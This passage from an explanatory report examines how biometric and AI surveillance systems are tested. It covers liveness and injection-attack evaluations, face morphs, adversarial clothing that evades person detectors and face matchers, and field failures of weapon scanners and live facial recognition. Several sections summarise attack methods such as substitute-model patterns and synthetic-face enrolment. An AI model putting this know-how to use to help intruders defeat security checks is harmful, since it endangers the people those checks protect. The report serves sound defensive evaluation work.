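According to Biometric Update's *IAD from Idemia PS blocks all biometric bypass attempts in BixeLab evaluation*, Idemia Public Security submitted its WebCapture software for a Level 2 injection test on Android and macOS. BixeLab used ten types of attack instrument, and no attack succeeded. The software wrongly rejected two of 300 genuine transactions, or 0.67%.

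The published figures don't show whether the 900 attempts in the report include the 300 genuine ones. A similar BixeLab test of a product from Aware suggests that they do. Biometric Update's *Accredited testing lab options grow as IAD providers seek edge* describes that test as 600 injection attacks and 300 genuine transactions, for a total of 900. If Idemia's test had the same design, there were an average of 60 attacks per species rather than 90.

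| Product | Type of test | Attacks | Genuine attempts | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verichains TrueID | Presentation, Level 3 | 100 | 40 | Tested in compliance; no error rates |
| Aware | Injection | 600 | 300 | No successful attacks, no genuine users rejected |
| Idemia WebCapture | Injection, Level 2 | Probably 600, possibly 900 | 300 | No successful attacks, two genuine users rejected |

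Even after 600 failed attacks, a small share of attacks could still succeed. The results cover only the attacks BixeLab chose. Idemia's test was at Level 2, so it is not evidence of how well the system would resist the more difficult attacks in a Level 3 test.

Accreditation for these tests is also uneven. The US laboratory accreditation programme, NVLAP, does not cover CEN/TS 18099. BixeLab described its injection test of another product, from Advance.AI, as closely aligned with the specification but not an accredited outcome. Switzerland's accreditation service has approved KPMG's laboratory in Zurich for the same kind of test. A buyer who requires an accredited result should check that the laboratory's accreditation covers injection testing, not just its other work.

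Vendors submit their own products for these evaluations and normally pay for the testing. The results can still be accurate, but vendors have little reason to announce poor ones, so published results are probably better than the market as a whole would get.

### Red teams without a script

A standard test repeats known attacks enough times to measure how often they succeed. A red team can abandon an attack that isn't working and pursue an unexpected weakness, but its report seldom includes a success rate that a buyer can compare with another product's. Two recent exercises had opposite results.

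Biometric Update's *Innovatrics strengthens biometric defenses with PAD, injection attack validation* describes a 16-day assessment in which the ethical-hacking company Citadelo attacked Innovatrics' identity-verification toolkit without access to the source code or internal documents. The testers analysed the software, interfered with it while it ran, and tried to replace the camera's feed. According to the two companies, none of the attacks got past the liveness check.

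The assessment took place during work for a customer that wanted independent proof. It is unclear from the account whether the customer or Innovatrics paid for it. Innovatrics sells the toolkit and Citadelo sells security testing, so both benefit from the publicity. The published summary omits the size of the team, the number of attempts and how close any of them came to succeeding. The test also resembles an attack by an outsider more than one by a former employee who knows the code, and a real attacker could continue for longer than 16 days.

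Separately from this exercise, CLR Labs renewed Innovatrics' Level 2 certificate for detecting presentation attacks and has since certified its injection detection at the High level, according to Biometric Update's *IAD vendors turn to standards testing as biometric injection attacks grow*. A scripted test and an unscripted one are stronger evidence together than either is alone, if both covered the same version of the product.

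Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, tested a Google feature that lets people use a selfie video to protect and recover their accounts. Biometric Update's *Reality Defender red team enrolls fake faces in Google’s biometric account protection* reports that a Reality Defender employee used commercially available software to enrol a synthetic face on a company-owned account, succeeding in both attempts. Google had launched the feature near the end of July and was still rolling it out.

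Two attempts are far too few to estimate a success rate. They prove that the attack could work on the tester's equipment, but not that it would work on other devices. The tester also didn't steal an account or its password, or impersonate someone whose face Google already had on file. Enrolling a new face is easier in one respect, because the fake doesn't have to resemble a particular person. Reality Defender sells deepfake detection, so it has a commercial interest in its conclusion that companies need it.

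For the office site, the result matters most at enrolment. A turnstile that stops every mask could still admit someone who enrolled as staff with a synthetic face and can reproduce it convincingly at the gate. The tester should therefore attack the enrolment process as well as the camera at the door.

### One photograph, two people

A face morph is a blend of two people's faces that a matcher accepts as a picture of either one. Suppose Ana agrees to help the stranger, and sends her employer a morph of their two faces as her badge photograph. With the match threshold at 0.60, the scores might look like this:

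| Photograph on file | Ana's live face | Stranger's live face |
|---|---|---|
| Ana's real photograph | 0.74, admitted | 0.47, refused |
| Morph of Ana and the stranger | 0.66, admitted | 0.63, admitted |

Liveness checks and injection tests are irrelevant here, because each person shows a real face to a real camera and only the picture on file is fake.

NIST's FATE MORPH evaluation tests both matchers and morph detectors. Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection* covers a talk in which NIST's Mei Ngan showed that matchers from five leading developers miss far fewer genuine matches than they did seven years ago, but have become little or no better at resisting morphs. One likely reason is that a good matcher has to tolerate changes in age, pose and lighting, and a morph may differ from each of the two faces it blends by no more than such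 a change. A buyer therefore can't assume that a more accurate matcher will reject morphs.

Some detectors examine the suspect photograph alone. Others, called differential detectors, compare it with a trusted picture of the person, such as one taken at the gate. Ngan said one of the leading differential detectors catches about 72% of morphs when it wrongly flags one genuine photograph in 100.

In a file of 1,000 employee photographs with one morph, such a detector would wrongly flag about ten genuine photographs and have a 28% chance of missing the morph. An office could easily retake ten photographs, but a passport authority with a million genuine applications would have about 10,000 false alarms to investigate. Ngan suggested running detectors in the background at first and checking later whether the flagged photographs were morphs.

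Another possibility is to search existing records with each new photograph and look for high match scores against more than one person. Early evidence suggests this could help with passport renewals. It would not help the office, because the stranger isn't on the staff list and the search would find only Ana. Ngan also argued for more trustworthy ways of taking photographs. An employer can do this simply by photographing new staff in person, so that nobody can submit an altered picture.

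### The DHS tests

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) has tested the separate parts of remote identity checks in its Remote Identity Validation Rally. In 2025, five vendors, including Aware, met all of DHS's high-performance goals for matching selfies. Results for document checks were much worse. Biometric Update's *Biometric injection attacks, AI-powered fake IDs move the fraud prevention goalposts* describes them as ranging from qualified success to abysmal failure among seven vendors chosen as the state of the art.

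A remote identity check has to verify both the document and the selfie. If an impostor puts his own photograph on a forged document, his selfie matches it and there is no fake face to detect. An employer that enrols staff remotely could buy one of the best matchers in the selfie test and still enrol an impostor. DHS is now starting a second series of tests, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric testing gets tougher as real-world demands grow*.

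### Fakes the developer has never seen

A liveness check trained on printed photographs and phone screens may learn to recognise paper and pixels rather than the signs of a live face. It will then do well in a test that uses more photographs and screens, but possibly badly against a mask. To measure this weakness, the tester has to use types of fake face that the developer did not train on.

FIDO's test shows whether a product can stop fakes that the vendor has been told about. The laboratory must give the vendor its recipes, procedures and materials well before testing starts. It also tailors four of the eight Level B species (types of fake) to the product's technology, which makes the test harder, but the vendor still knows which fakes to expect. A pass is useful, since many attackers will use familiar fakes, but the test isn't designed to show how the product would handle a new kind of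 mask.

LivDet-Face, a competition organised by CITeR and two universities, hides its test material from entrants instead. Biometric Update's *Mitek's passive liveness impresses in biometric image benchmark* reports that entrants in the 2026 image category submitted their software in sealed packages, which the organisers ran on their own offline servers so that nobody could send the test images back to a developer. For every entry, an image that scored 50 or more counted as genuine. According to Mitek, which sells liveness detection, the images included printed faces, screen replays and 3D masks, and some of the attack conditions were new to the entrants.

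Mitek says that its entries took the top three places, but the available results don't include their error rates, so the winner's could be 0.5% or 15%. In the 2024 competition, the best entry had an average classification error of 4.93% and the runner-up, now a Mitek product, had 5.53%. This kind of average normally combines the error rates on fake and genuine faces. An average of 5% could therefore come from a product that accepts no fakes but rejects 10% of real people, or from one that accepts 10% of fakes but rejects no real people.

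Mitek also reports an APCER of zero in a separate US government assessment, but the account omits the BPCER and the number of attacks and species. The LivDet image category also used stored files, so it tested the software without the camera. A real turnstile might capture fewer of the details that reveal a mask, or it might have a depth sensor that makes masks easier to detect.

NIST's work on morphs is more direct evidence that new species are a problem. NIST adds new kinds of morph to its tests as they appear, including two recent ones made with diffusion models, and Ngan said that detectors that examine a single photograph still have trouble generalising to unfamiliar morphs. That finding may not apply to masks, but it makes a test limited to announced species less convincing.

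A buyer could ask the laboratory to keep two or three species of fake secret from the vendor and report their results separately. If the turnstile stopped 99% of the announced fakes and 70% of the secret ones, the lower figure would better indicate how well it might stop new fakes. The secret fakes would have to be about as difficult to detect as the others, or the gap might only reflect better masks.

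New fakes also appear after testing ends. Carta says full testing under the European scheme takes place every two years, with surveillance in between. When a vendor changes its product, it can submit an impact analysis and have the laboratory retest only the affected part. A new screen detector, for example, might need retesting only with screens. But attackers can change their methods while the product stays the same, so an owner should ask which attack species the laboratory has added since the last full test and whether anyone has tried them on the installed version.

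## How are cameras and face matchers tested against adversarial patterns?

An adversarial pattern is computed to make a model err. Unlike a mask, it doesn't have to resemble an employee or anything else, and it wouldn't hide the wearer from a guard. An intruder might wear one at the fence so that the detector doesn't report a person, or an impostor might wear one at the turnstile so that the matcher identifies him as an employee.

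### Why a pattern works, and why it often weakens

Training adjusts a detector's parameters until some combinations of edges, colours and textures raise the score for "person" and others lower it. This works well on images like those in the training set, but the scores for very different images may be meaningless. Thousands of pixels contribute to each score, and in a random pattern their effects mostly cancel out. An adversarial pattern is computed so that many small effects push the score in the same direction.

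The attacker loses control of the pattern's pixels once it is printed. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the pattern looks different when cloth folds or the light changes. At a distance, neighbouring parts of the pattern blend into a single pixel. Each make of camera also sharpens and compresses its pictures differently.

*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a study by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues from RAND, a US research organisation, tested whether patterns could hide a Jeep from a drone's camera. Patterns added to images digitally cut detection rates to nearly zero on three models. Printed patterns worked much less well, and had no effect once the drone was above about 100 feet, because the camera could no longer resolve them. At 100 feet, two of the models still reported the Jeep, but as two separate objects.

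### Designing a physical trial

A convincing trial at the fence would need the following:

| Part of the trial | The mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|
| A control garment with a random pattern, and ordinary clothes | Crediting the computed pattern with misses that any odd clothing would cause |
| Several cameras and distances | Generalising from one lens at one range |
| Moving volunteers of different builds | Relying on one flattering pose |
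| Daylight and infrared | Assuming that a daytime result holds at night |
| Models that the testers could not inspect | Giving the attacker knowledge that an intruder would lack |
| A success measure fixed beforehand | Choosing the measure that gives the best figure |

The two kinds of infrared camera are near-infrared cameras, which light the scene with a lamp that people can't see, and thermal cameras, which record heat. A pattern that is obvious in daylight may be invisible to both.

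The test needs 216 walks, 72 per garment, to cover every combination of three garments, six volunteers, three distances, two cameras, and day and night sessions. Each walk counts as one trial, however many frames the camera records.

Testers should judge an attack by the site's own confidence threshold and alarm rule, because a published success measure may count attacks that would still raise the alarm. *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) counts an attack as successful if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 has an overlap above 0.5 with the correct box around the wearer. The overlap is the area the two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If the detector draws a box around only the wearer's legs, the overlap might be 0.4, so the attack would count as successful even though that box could still raise the alarm.

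That study used a clear measure, compared adversarial patterns with random ones, and tested two of the defences against attacks adapted to them. But it filmed only two actors, both between 178 and 188 cm tall, turning in circles. The footage covers many angles but few body shapes and ways of moving.

### Trials of patterned clothing

*Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) tested YOLOv9, a widely used detector, on thermal images of volunteers wearing three kinds of clothing. The control garment made a large difference to how the results could be interpreted.

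| Clothing | Attack success indoors | Attack success outdoors |
|---|---|---|
| Computed pattern | 80.11% | 76.85% |
| Random pattern | 26.53% | 23.03% |
| Ordinary clothes | 7.12% | 8.38% |

Indoors, the computed pattern raised the success rate by about 73 percentage points over ordinary clothes, while the random pattern raised it by 19. Computing the pattern therefore added about 54 points, and it added about the same outdoors. An intruder who knew nothing about machine learning might still get some benefit from odd clothing, though far less than from a computed pattern.

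Adversarial clothing used to fail often when seen from some angles. *AdvTiles* (2026) reports a success rate above 90% at most angles around the wearer, while another adversarial pattern's rate varied widely with angle and ordinary camouflage had almost no effect. A trial that filmed people only from the front could have ranked the two adversarial patterns differently.

The largest of these trials, *Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026), tested detectors that combine a visible and a thermal image. Volunteers walked in groups of two to four, at distances of 2 to 15 metres, and the researchers compared the adversarial clothing with three controls. They report that it evaded several detectors with different ways of combining the images. The 116 videos yielded 5,220 pairs of images, an average of 45 per video. The pairs are not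 independent tests, because images taken a second apart show the same people in the same clothes and place.

Test results also depend on the detector. *VFACamou* (2026) computed its pattern using one detector, Faster R-CNN, and then tried the printed version on several others, which is closer to the situation of an intruder who doesn't know which detector a site uses. One of the older patterns it compared had an attack score of 47.78 against YOLOv8 but 0.12 against YOLOv9, so a vendor's result for last year's detector may not apply to this year's.

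### Four questions about the whole system

Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026) review this research in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*. For each attack, they ask whether the error persists over time, which sensors it affects, what carries the pattern, and what happens to the system as a whole.

Most adversarial patterns are always visible, but researchers have built clothing with a pattern that the wearer can activate. A camera may work normally until then, so tests of such clothing have to cover it with the pattern both on and off.

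Attacks can cause other failures besides a missed person. Some produce false detections that could swamp a guard with alarms. Others target the tracker, the software that links detection boxes in successive frames into one person's path. If the tracker gives an intruder a new identity every two seconds, a rule that requires the same person to stay in a zone for five seconds will never raise an alarm, even if the detector finds him in every frame.

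This kind of failure can happen without an attacker. Zhang and colleagues describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before the crash and discarded her tracking history each time, so it could not predict her path even though the sensors had detected her. Uber later changed the software to keep the history.

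In their review, Dela Cruz and colleagues arrange tests in five stages: digital images, short-range laboratory trials, changes in distance and camera, persistence over time, and combined sensors. Most papers cover the early stages, and far fewer cover all five. The review doesn't calculate an overall success rate, which would mean little because the papers' measures vary so much.

### From missed frames to missed people

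Suppose a man in a patterned jacket takes ten seconds to walk past the fence camera. At ten frames a second, the detector processes 100 frames, and it misses him in each with probability 0.9. If the misses are independent, the chance that it misses him in all 100 is

```
0.9^100 ≈ 0.00003
```

or about one walk in 38,000. Zhang and colleagues make a similar calculation for a vehicle. Even if a pattern worked in 99% of frames, video at 30 frames a second would give a correct detection every 3.3 seconds on average, which they consider enough to follow the vehicle.

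They note that this assumes uncorrelated errors, which is doubtful. Neighbouring frames show nearly the same jacket, pose, light and background, so a detector that misses the man in one frame will probably miss him in the next. In every row of the table below, the detector misses him in 90% of frames on average, and the rows differ only in how long each hit or miss lasts.

| How long each result lasts | Independent results in 100 frames | Chance of missing him throughout |
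|---|---|---|
| 1 frame | 100 | 0.00003 |
| 10 frames | 10 | 0.35 |
| 20 frames | 5 | 0.59 |
| The whole walk | 1 | 0.90 |

If results last for two seconds at a time, the man gets past undetected on more than half of his walks. Some researchers now aim for this persistence. *Physically Realistic Sequence-Level Adversarial Clothing for Robust Human-Detection Evasion* (2025) describes clothing designed to keep a detector's confidence low throughout a video rather than in separate frames, and reports that it worked in digital and physical experiments.

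The alarm rule can undo the reassuring result even if the misses are independent. Suppose the software alerts the guard only after three detections in a row, to reduce false alarms. If the detector has a 10% chance of detecting the man in each frame, it detects him at least once on nearly every walk, but the software alerts the guard on only about 8% of walks.

Per-frame results therefore reveal very little about alarms. *VFACamou* still measures success as the share of frames in which the detector misses the person. A score of 80% could mean an alarm on every walk, on one walk in five, or on none. A buyer should ask for the share of walks that raised no alarm and the longest run of missed frames.

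### Face recognition in near-infrared

Some access systems use near-infrared cameras because they work in the dark and are less affected by changes in room lighting. Near-infrared images also vary less than colour ones, so it seemed plausible that these systems would be harder to fool with patterns. In *Accessorize in the Dark*, Cohen and Sharif tested this with three volunteers wearing patterned glasses.

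Cohen and Sharif attacked six models, with full knowledge of each. Every volunteer made one attempt to be mistaken for anybody else ("dodging") and one to be mistaken for a randomly chosen person, for a total of 36 attacks. The researchers took ten images of each attack.

| Model | Dodging | Impersonation | Successful impersonation images, by volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightCNN | 93% | 100% | 10, 10, 10 |
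| LightCNN-DVG | 100% | 97% | 9, 10, 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 100 people enrolled | 100% | 67% | 0, 10, 10 |
| LightCNN-DVG, 10 people enrolled | 100% | 77% | 10, 10, 3 |
| LightCNN-Rob, trained to resist attacks | 97% | 37% | 10, 0, 1 |
| ResNeSt | 100% | 90% | 10, 7, 10 |

According to the abstract, at least 96.66% of dodging attempts succeeded, but the figure for LightCNN is 93.33%. The discrepancy hardly matters, because either figure refutes the idea that near-infrared is inherently safe.

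The impersonation percentages could have been very different with three other volunteers. Each comes from only three pairs of attacker and target, and the ten images of a pair tend to succeed or fail together. LightCNN-Rob's 37%, for example, is the average of one attack that worked on all ten images, one that worked on a single image and one that never worked.

Fooling the models in the experiment was easier than fooling the turnstile would be. The models named the most similar enrolled person, so an attacker only had to look more like the target than like anyone else enrolled. The turnstile would require the similarity score to reach the match threshold as well, and the top score might fall short. The experiment was also limited to images from one dark room. But the volunteers wore real glasses in front of a real camera, which makes the result much stronger than one from edited image files.

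Cohen and Sharif also tested each pair of glasses on models it wasn't made for. Between the main LightCNN versions, dodging still worked in 23% to 63% of images and impersonation in at most 37%. No impersonation carried over between LightCNN and ResNeSt, which has a different design. This fits tests with *FACESEC*, a 2021 framework for evaluating face recognition, in which knowing a network's architecture helped attackers more than knowing its training data. Keeping the design secret may therefore help, but an attacker who can buy the same turnstile may be able to extract the model.

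Cohen and Sharif suggest having a person check that nobody is wearing a facial accessory, a simple countermeasure that needs no new software. A guard at a staffed turnstile could ask people to take off their glasses.

### A red team against a commercial service

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, records that its own AI red team attacked a commercial face-identification service in an exercise dated January 2020. The fullest description is on the *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, an early catalogue of attacks on machine learning. The team used a valid account to find out which people the service could identify. It could not inspect the service's model, so it built a substitute from public data and used that to compute a physical pattern. The service then identified a face as the person the team had chosen.

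This was closer to a real attack than Cohen and Sharif's experiment, because the team started without the model and had to get useful information from the service itself. Better control of accounts might have stopped the attack before anyone computed a pattern, which testers can't learn from a laboratory test that gives them the model at the start.

The record is weak evidence about risk because it omits the service's name, the number of attempts, the success rate and the conditions, and cites no published report. The team also submitted its images through the service's programming interface, so the exercise doesn't show that the pattern would have worked at a door with a fixed camera and a guard nearby.

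### Are these attacks practical?

Zhang and colleagues concluded that patterns designed to hide objects pose less risk to the US military than academic research implies. Their drone would normally fly much higher than 100 feet, and they estimate that a pattern might have to be the size of a football field to work at that height. The attacker also can't choose the camera's angle or distance. Cheaper methods of concealment often work better, and the pattern may not fool a second type of sensor.

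They also failed to reproduce some published attacks and suspected that researchers had picked their best examples. The same concern applies to the clothing trials above, because each pattern's developers ran the tests. Replication by an independent laboratory would be stronger evidence than another high score from a developer.

Limited knowledge hindered attackers less in RAND's tests. On a simple image classifier with 73% accuracy, a digital attack with full knowledge reduced accuracy to 8%. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the architecture still reduced it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues warn that their small, uniform set of images may have made it unusually easy to build a good substitute model.

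In two known cases, attackers fooled automated checks without a computed pattern. In a 2022 incident in MITRE's catalogue, criminals altered company logos by hand on fake websites. The changes fooled an image classifier, but other parts of the system flagged the sites. In the other case, a man used wigs and forged driving licences to pass automated identity checks and collected at least $3.4 million in false unemployment claims. A trial at the fence should therefore include plain disguises and simple concealment. If these work as well as the patterned jacket, fixing only the weakness to patterns will not keep intruders out.

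RAND's study covers a few models and one vehicle, and its latest sources date from 2022. Later work addresses some of the limits on attacks that it describes. Zhang and colleagues wrote that attacks were limited to one type of sensor, but the visible-thermal trial reports success against both types of camera at once. *AdvTiles* reduces the viewing-angle problem, and clothing designed to work throughout a video weakens the argument that a few stray detections will give the wearer away. None of these trials shows that clothing would also defeat radar or a vibration sensor on the fence.

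Distance still limits adversarial patterns, but it matters less on the ground. The visible-thermal trial stopped at 15 metres, about half of RAND's 100 feet, so the two results don't conflict. The number of pixels across the pattern matters more than the distance itself, and it also depends on the lens and the camera's resolution. A pattern that fails at the far end of the fence might work near the camera, and at the turnstile the attacker stands within a metre of the lens.

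Zhang and colleagues also note that developers can easily retrain a model against a particular pattern once they know about it. Discovering the pattern is difficult because a successful attack triggers no alarm. They recommend monitoring the system for unusual failures. At the office site, a guard could regularly compare a sample of recorded video with the alarm log to look for people the detector missed.

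## Did tests before deployment predict performance in use?

Comparing recorded video with the alarm log shows what a camera missed after installation. Establishing whether an earlier test should have predicted those misses is harder, because it requires records of both the test and the system in use, and public cases rarely provide both. When the two records disagree, either nobody tested the condition that caused the failure, somebody tested it and the buyer ignored the result, or the system or one of its settings changed after the test. More testing before purchase would help only in the first case.

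### How many alarms are real?

A weapons scanner can perform exactly as its test predicted and still give mostly false alarms, because very few people carry weapons. If one in 100,000 people entering a building is armed, a scanner that detects 90% of armed people and gives a false alarm for 1% of everyone else will give about 1,100 false alarms for each armed person it detects.

```
armed people detected      = 1 × 0.90       = 0.9
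false alarms               = 99,999 × 0.01  ≈ 1,000
share of alarms that are real = 0.9 / 1,000.9 ≈ 0.0009, about 1 in 1,100
```

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even a scanner that caught every armed person would give about 1,000 false alarms for each real one. Cutting the false alarm rate to 0.1% would help much more, since about one alarm in 110 would then be real.

In a laboratory test of the same scanner, about 99% of the alarms will be real if half the volunteers carry a weapon. The vendor can report that figure truthfully, but guards at the building will search hundreds of people and find nothing, and they may well search less carefully as a result. A buyer should therefore ask for the detection rate and the false alarm rate separately, then apply them to the number of people who use the entrance.

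### Evolv's scanners in schools

Evolv Technologies sells walk-through scanners that use machine learning to tell weapons from harmless objects. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, accused the company of falsely claiming that its Express scanners would detect all weapons and were more accurate than metal detectors. More than 800 schools had the scanners. The case led to a proposed settlement rather than a trial, so the FTC's claims described below are allegations.

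In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that somebody then used to stab a student. The school raised the scanner's sensitivity, and the false alarm rate reached 50%. If that means the scanner flagged half of all pupils without a weapon, a school of 1,000 would have to search about 500 pupils every morning. In 2023 Evolv introduced a more sensitive setting meant to detect more knives, but said it would still miss some, would cause more false alarms and might require schools to add staff.

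The false alarms at the school followed a change of setting, so a test at the old sensitivity would not have predicted them. The missed knife is harder to explain. In its announcement, the FTC contrasts Evolv's advertising with failures in use, but doesn't identify any test with knives that the school had seen before it bought the scanner. This leaves open whether there was no such test or there was one and it was ignored. The proposed order would bar Evolv from misrepresenting its test results, accuracy and false alarm rates.

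### New York's subway pilot

New York's police tried Evolv scanners at 20 subway stations over 30 days in the summer of 2024. According to City & State (2024), the police reported 2,749 scans, 12 knives and 118 false positives (4.29% of scans), and did not mention any guns. If each knife set off one alarm, about one in 11 of the 130 alarms was for a knife. amNewYork noted that it was unclear whether the false alarms were for suspected knives or suspected guns.

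The Legal Aid Society called the pilot "objectively a failure", partly because it found no guns. Finding no guns is weak evidence about the scanner, because the people scanned may not have carried any. If one rider in 10,000 carried a gun, there would be a 76% chance that none of the 2,749 people scanned had one. At one in 1,000, the chance would be about 6%. An armed rider could also have refused the search, and ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* reports that the police did not say how many riders refused.

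The police had no contract with Evolv, so the pilot was itself a test before a possible purchase. It gave a false alarm rate, but the number of weapons that went undetected is unknown. To estimate that number, the police would have had to send testers through with known objects or search a sample of the riders who set off no alarm. The police also left out how long each screening took and how many officers the scanners needed, which probably matter as much as accuracy in a busy station.

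### A gun outside the camera's view

Omnilert's software scans video from a building's existing cameras for visible guns. Nashville's school district agreed to a two-year, $1 million contract for it that took effect in February 2024, according to News From The States. On 22 January 2025, a student shot and killed a classmate in the cafeteria of Antioch High School, and the software raised no alarm before or during the shooting.

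The district and the company gave different reasons for the missed detection. District officials said the student had been too far from the cameras, Musa reported for CNN. Omnilert's chief executive told Gizmodo that the weapon had not been visible (*School's AI Gun Detector Failed to Detect Gun in Nashville School Shooting*). In a later statement, published with WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said the district had put the software on about a quarter of the school's cameras, and that the only one in the cafeteria had pointed at a different part of the room.

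The two accounts would call for different tests. If the gunman was too far away, somebody needed to measure the distance at which the installed camera could still detect a gun, and if he was out of view, to check which parts of the room the cameras covered. Testing the neural network on labelled images would not reveal either problem. A tester could have found both by walking through the cafeteria with a replica gun while the school was empty.

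The same camera later detected guns drawn by police, which shows that the camera, software and alert were connected, but not how far away the software could detect a gun. Omnilert says the later detection proves the system was working. A lawsuit by one of the wounded students gives Omnilert a reason to blame the choice of cameras. In its statement, Omnilert says the district chose them, but mentions no test of what they could see. The most likely explanation is therefore that nobody had tested the system under these conditions, though the public record can't rule out a warning that somebody ignored. The district has since put Omnilert on more cameras and added Evolv's scanners.

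### An alert that somebody had already cancelled

In October 2025, Omnilert's gun detection system wrongly flagged a student at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, as possibly carrying a gun. He was holding a bag of chips, and police drew their guns on him. The state's inspector general for education concluded that the student's hand movement, not the bag, had triggered the alert, according to The Baltimore Banner. The inspector general found no sign of bias in the system but called for more training.

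The more serious failure came after the alert. Baltimore County Public Schools' *Staff and Community Update* (2025) indicates that staff had cancelled the alert by 7:06 p.m., but the principal still reported it at 7:17. The human check had worked, but it did not stop the response. A lower false alarm rate would make such incidents rarer, but testing a detector on images, however many are used, does not show whether a cancellation reaches everyone who received the alert.

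The district could have found this weakness only by rehearsing a false alarm from start to finish and cancelling it halfway through. The public accounts don't show whether it had done so. It responded by planning to retrain staff, which fits a failure of procedure better than a failure of the model.

Covert tests at airports have exposed similar problems. John Roth, then inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security, told Congress in November 2015 that auditors with no special training had tried to get past checkpoints at eight airports. He said the failures involved technology, procedures and human error. The detailed results are classified, though press reports of a leak earlier that year said undercover testers had carried banned items past screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. These results are too old to describe today's checkpoints, and Roth gave no breakdown of the causes.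 But because his auditors tested the whole checkpoint, they could detect both machines that failed to raise an alarm and screeners who ignored a correct one.

### The UK's live facial recognition trials

Live facial recognition has a much better test record than weapons detection. The system compares the faces of people passing police cameras with a watchlist and alerts an officer to a possible match. The trials measured how often it recognised people on the list and how often it gave false alerts for people who weren't.

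In *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) tested NEC's NeoFace software for the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the UK's measurement institute. In summer 2022, volunteers walked past the cameras among ordinary crowds during five police deployments in London and Cardiff. The operational watchlists excluded the volunteers so that officers would not stop them. NPL then replayed the video against a test watchlist containing the volunteers' photographs and about 178,000 custody images. To measure false alerts, NPL used only the custody images.

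At NeoFace's default threshold of 0.6, the software recognised volunteers on 89% of their passes. Mansfield put the false alert rate at about one in 6,000 people for a watchlist of 10,000 images. There were no false alerts at 0.64. At 0.58 and 0.56 there were enough false alerts to show that Black volunteers were significantly more likely to trigger one than Asian or White volunteers, so Mansfield recommended a threshold of 0.6 or above where possible.

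The National Physical Laboratory's *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026) reports a test of a second product on the same recordings. Corsight uses a different scale, so its threshold of 55 can't be compared with NEC's 0.6. The false alert rates below are for the full watchlist of 180,000 images, except in the last column.

| Threshold | Watchlisted people recognised | False alert rate, everyone | False alert rate, Black women | False alert rate, White volunteers | Expected rate with 18,000 images |
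|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 5.02% | 0.12% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 2.67% | 0% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 0.83% | 0% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 0.33% | 0% | 1 in 20,000 |
| 63 | 83.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Below 1 in 20,000 |

NPL considered the software equitable at a threshold of 55 because the differences between groups were not statistically significant. But the test had very little power to detect a difference at that threshold, because it recorded only seven false alerts, from three of the 401 volunteers. The group averages imply that one Black woman accounted for five of the seven, and that the system wrongly matched her on about half of her walks. The overall false alert rate of 0.17% would have greatly understated her risk.

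At a threshold of 50, the difference was significant. With a watchlist of 18,000, the expected false alert rate for Black women was about one in 375, well above the limit of one in 1,000 that police guidance suggests for most operations. An operator who lowered the threshold from 55 to 50 would recognise about two more people in every 100 on the watchlist, but 50 is below the range in which NPL considered the software fair.

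### Did the false alerts match the trials?

The Metropolitan Police in London used NeoFace at a minimum threshold of 0.6 until July 2024, when it moved to 0.64. Its later results are broadly what the trial would suggest, and are the best match between a test and later use among these cases. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) reports that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras in a six-month pilot in Croydon, and that the force counted one false alert. At the rate Mansfield measured for a threshold of 0.6 and 10,000 images, there would have been about 78 false alerts. That estimate depends on the size of the Croydon watchlist, and the count of one false alert is the force's own.

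Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition rollout widens as police oversight rules take shape* describes a less reassuring case from February 2024, before the threshold changed. The force's system matched Shaun Thompson to a watchlist photograph of his brother, and officers stopped and questioned him. NPL's volunteers were extras and police cadets, and the other images came from custody records, so the false alert test would have included few brothers, if any. A low false alert rate among strangers is a poor guide to the risk for close relatives. A threshold of 0.64 would have prevented the match only if the two faces' similarity score was below it.

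None of these street figures shows how many wanted people the cameras missed. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025* (2026), an official record of port operations, begins with three days at Holyhead in which the cameras checked 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 and raised no alerts. Nobody on the list may have passed the cameras, or the cameras may have missed everyone who did. NPL avoided this uncertainty by recruiting people whose presence it could log.

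Arrest counts don't show how well the system performed in use either. Suffolk's police reported four arrests across three deployments in August, but two of the arrests took place during a deployment in which the system gave no alerts.

### The thresholds set in 2026

Biometric Update's *UK sets rules for live facial recognition in immigration enforcement* reports that in October 2026 the Home Office published a policy for its Immigration Enforcement officers that keeps the facial recognition threshold at 0.64. Immigration Enforcement's *IE LFR SOP V1.0*, the procedure it used in November 2025, already required a threshold above 0.64, on the grounds that NPL had found no bias at that level. The policy does not bind police forces, which choose their own settings. The Metropolitan Police and South Wales Police use 0.64, and Essex Police used 55 on Corsight's scale.

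Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* describes 0.64 as NPL's recommendation, but Mansfield's report recommends 0.6 or above. The stricter setting is a policy choice with some support from the test, since false alerts disappeared at 0.64. That figure applies only to NeoFace. If Immigration Enforcement bought another product, or NEC changed how NeoFace computes scores, 0.64 could be a much stricter or looser setting.

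Under the policy, the false alert rate should also generally be 0.1% or lower, which is a loose limit compared with recent results. In a crowd the size of Croydon's, it would allow about 470 false alerts, whereas the police counted one.

### Why did Essex find only half?

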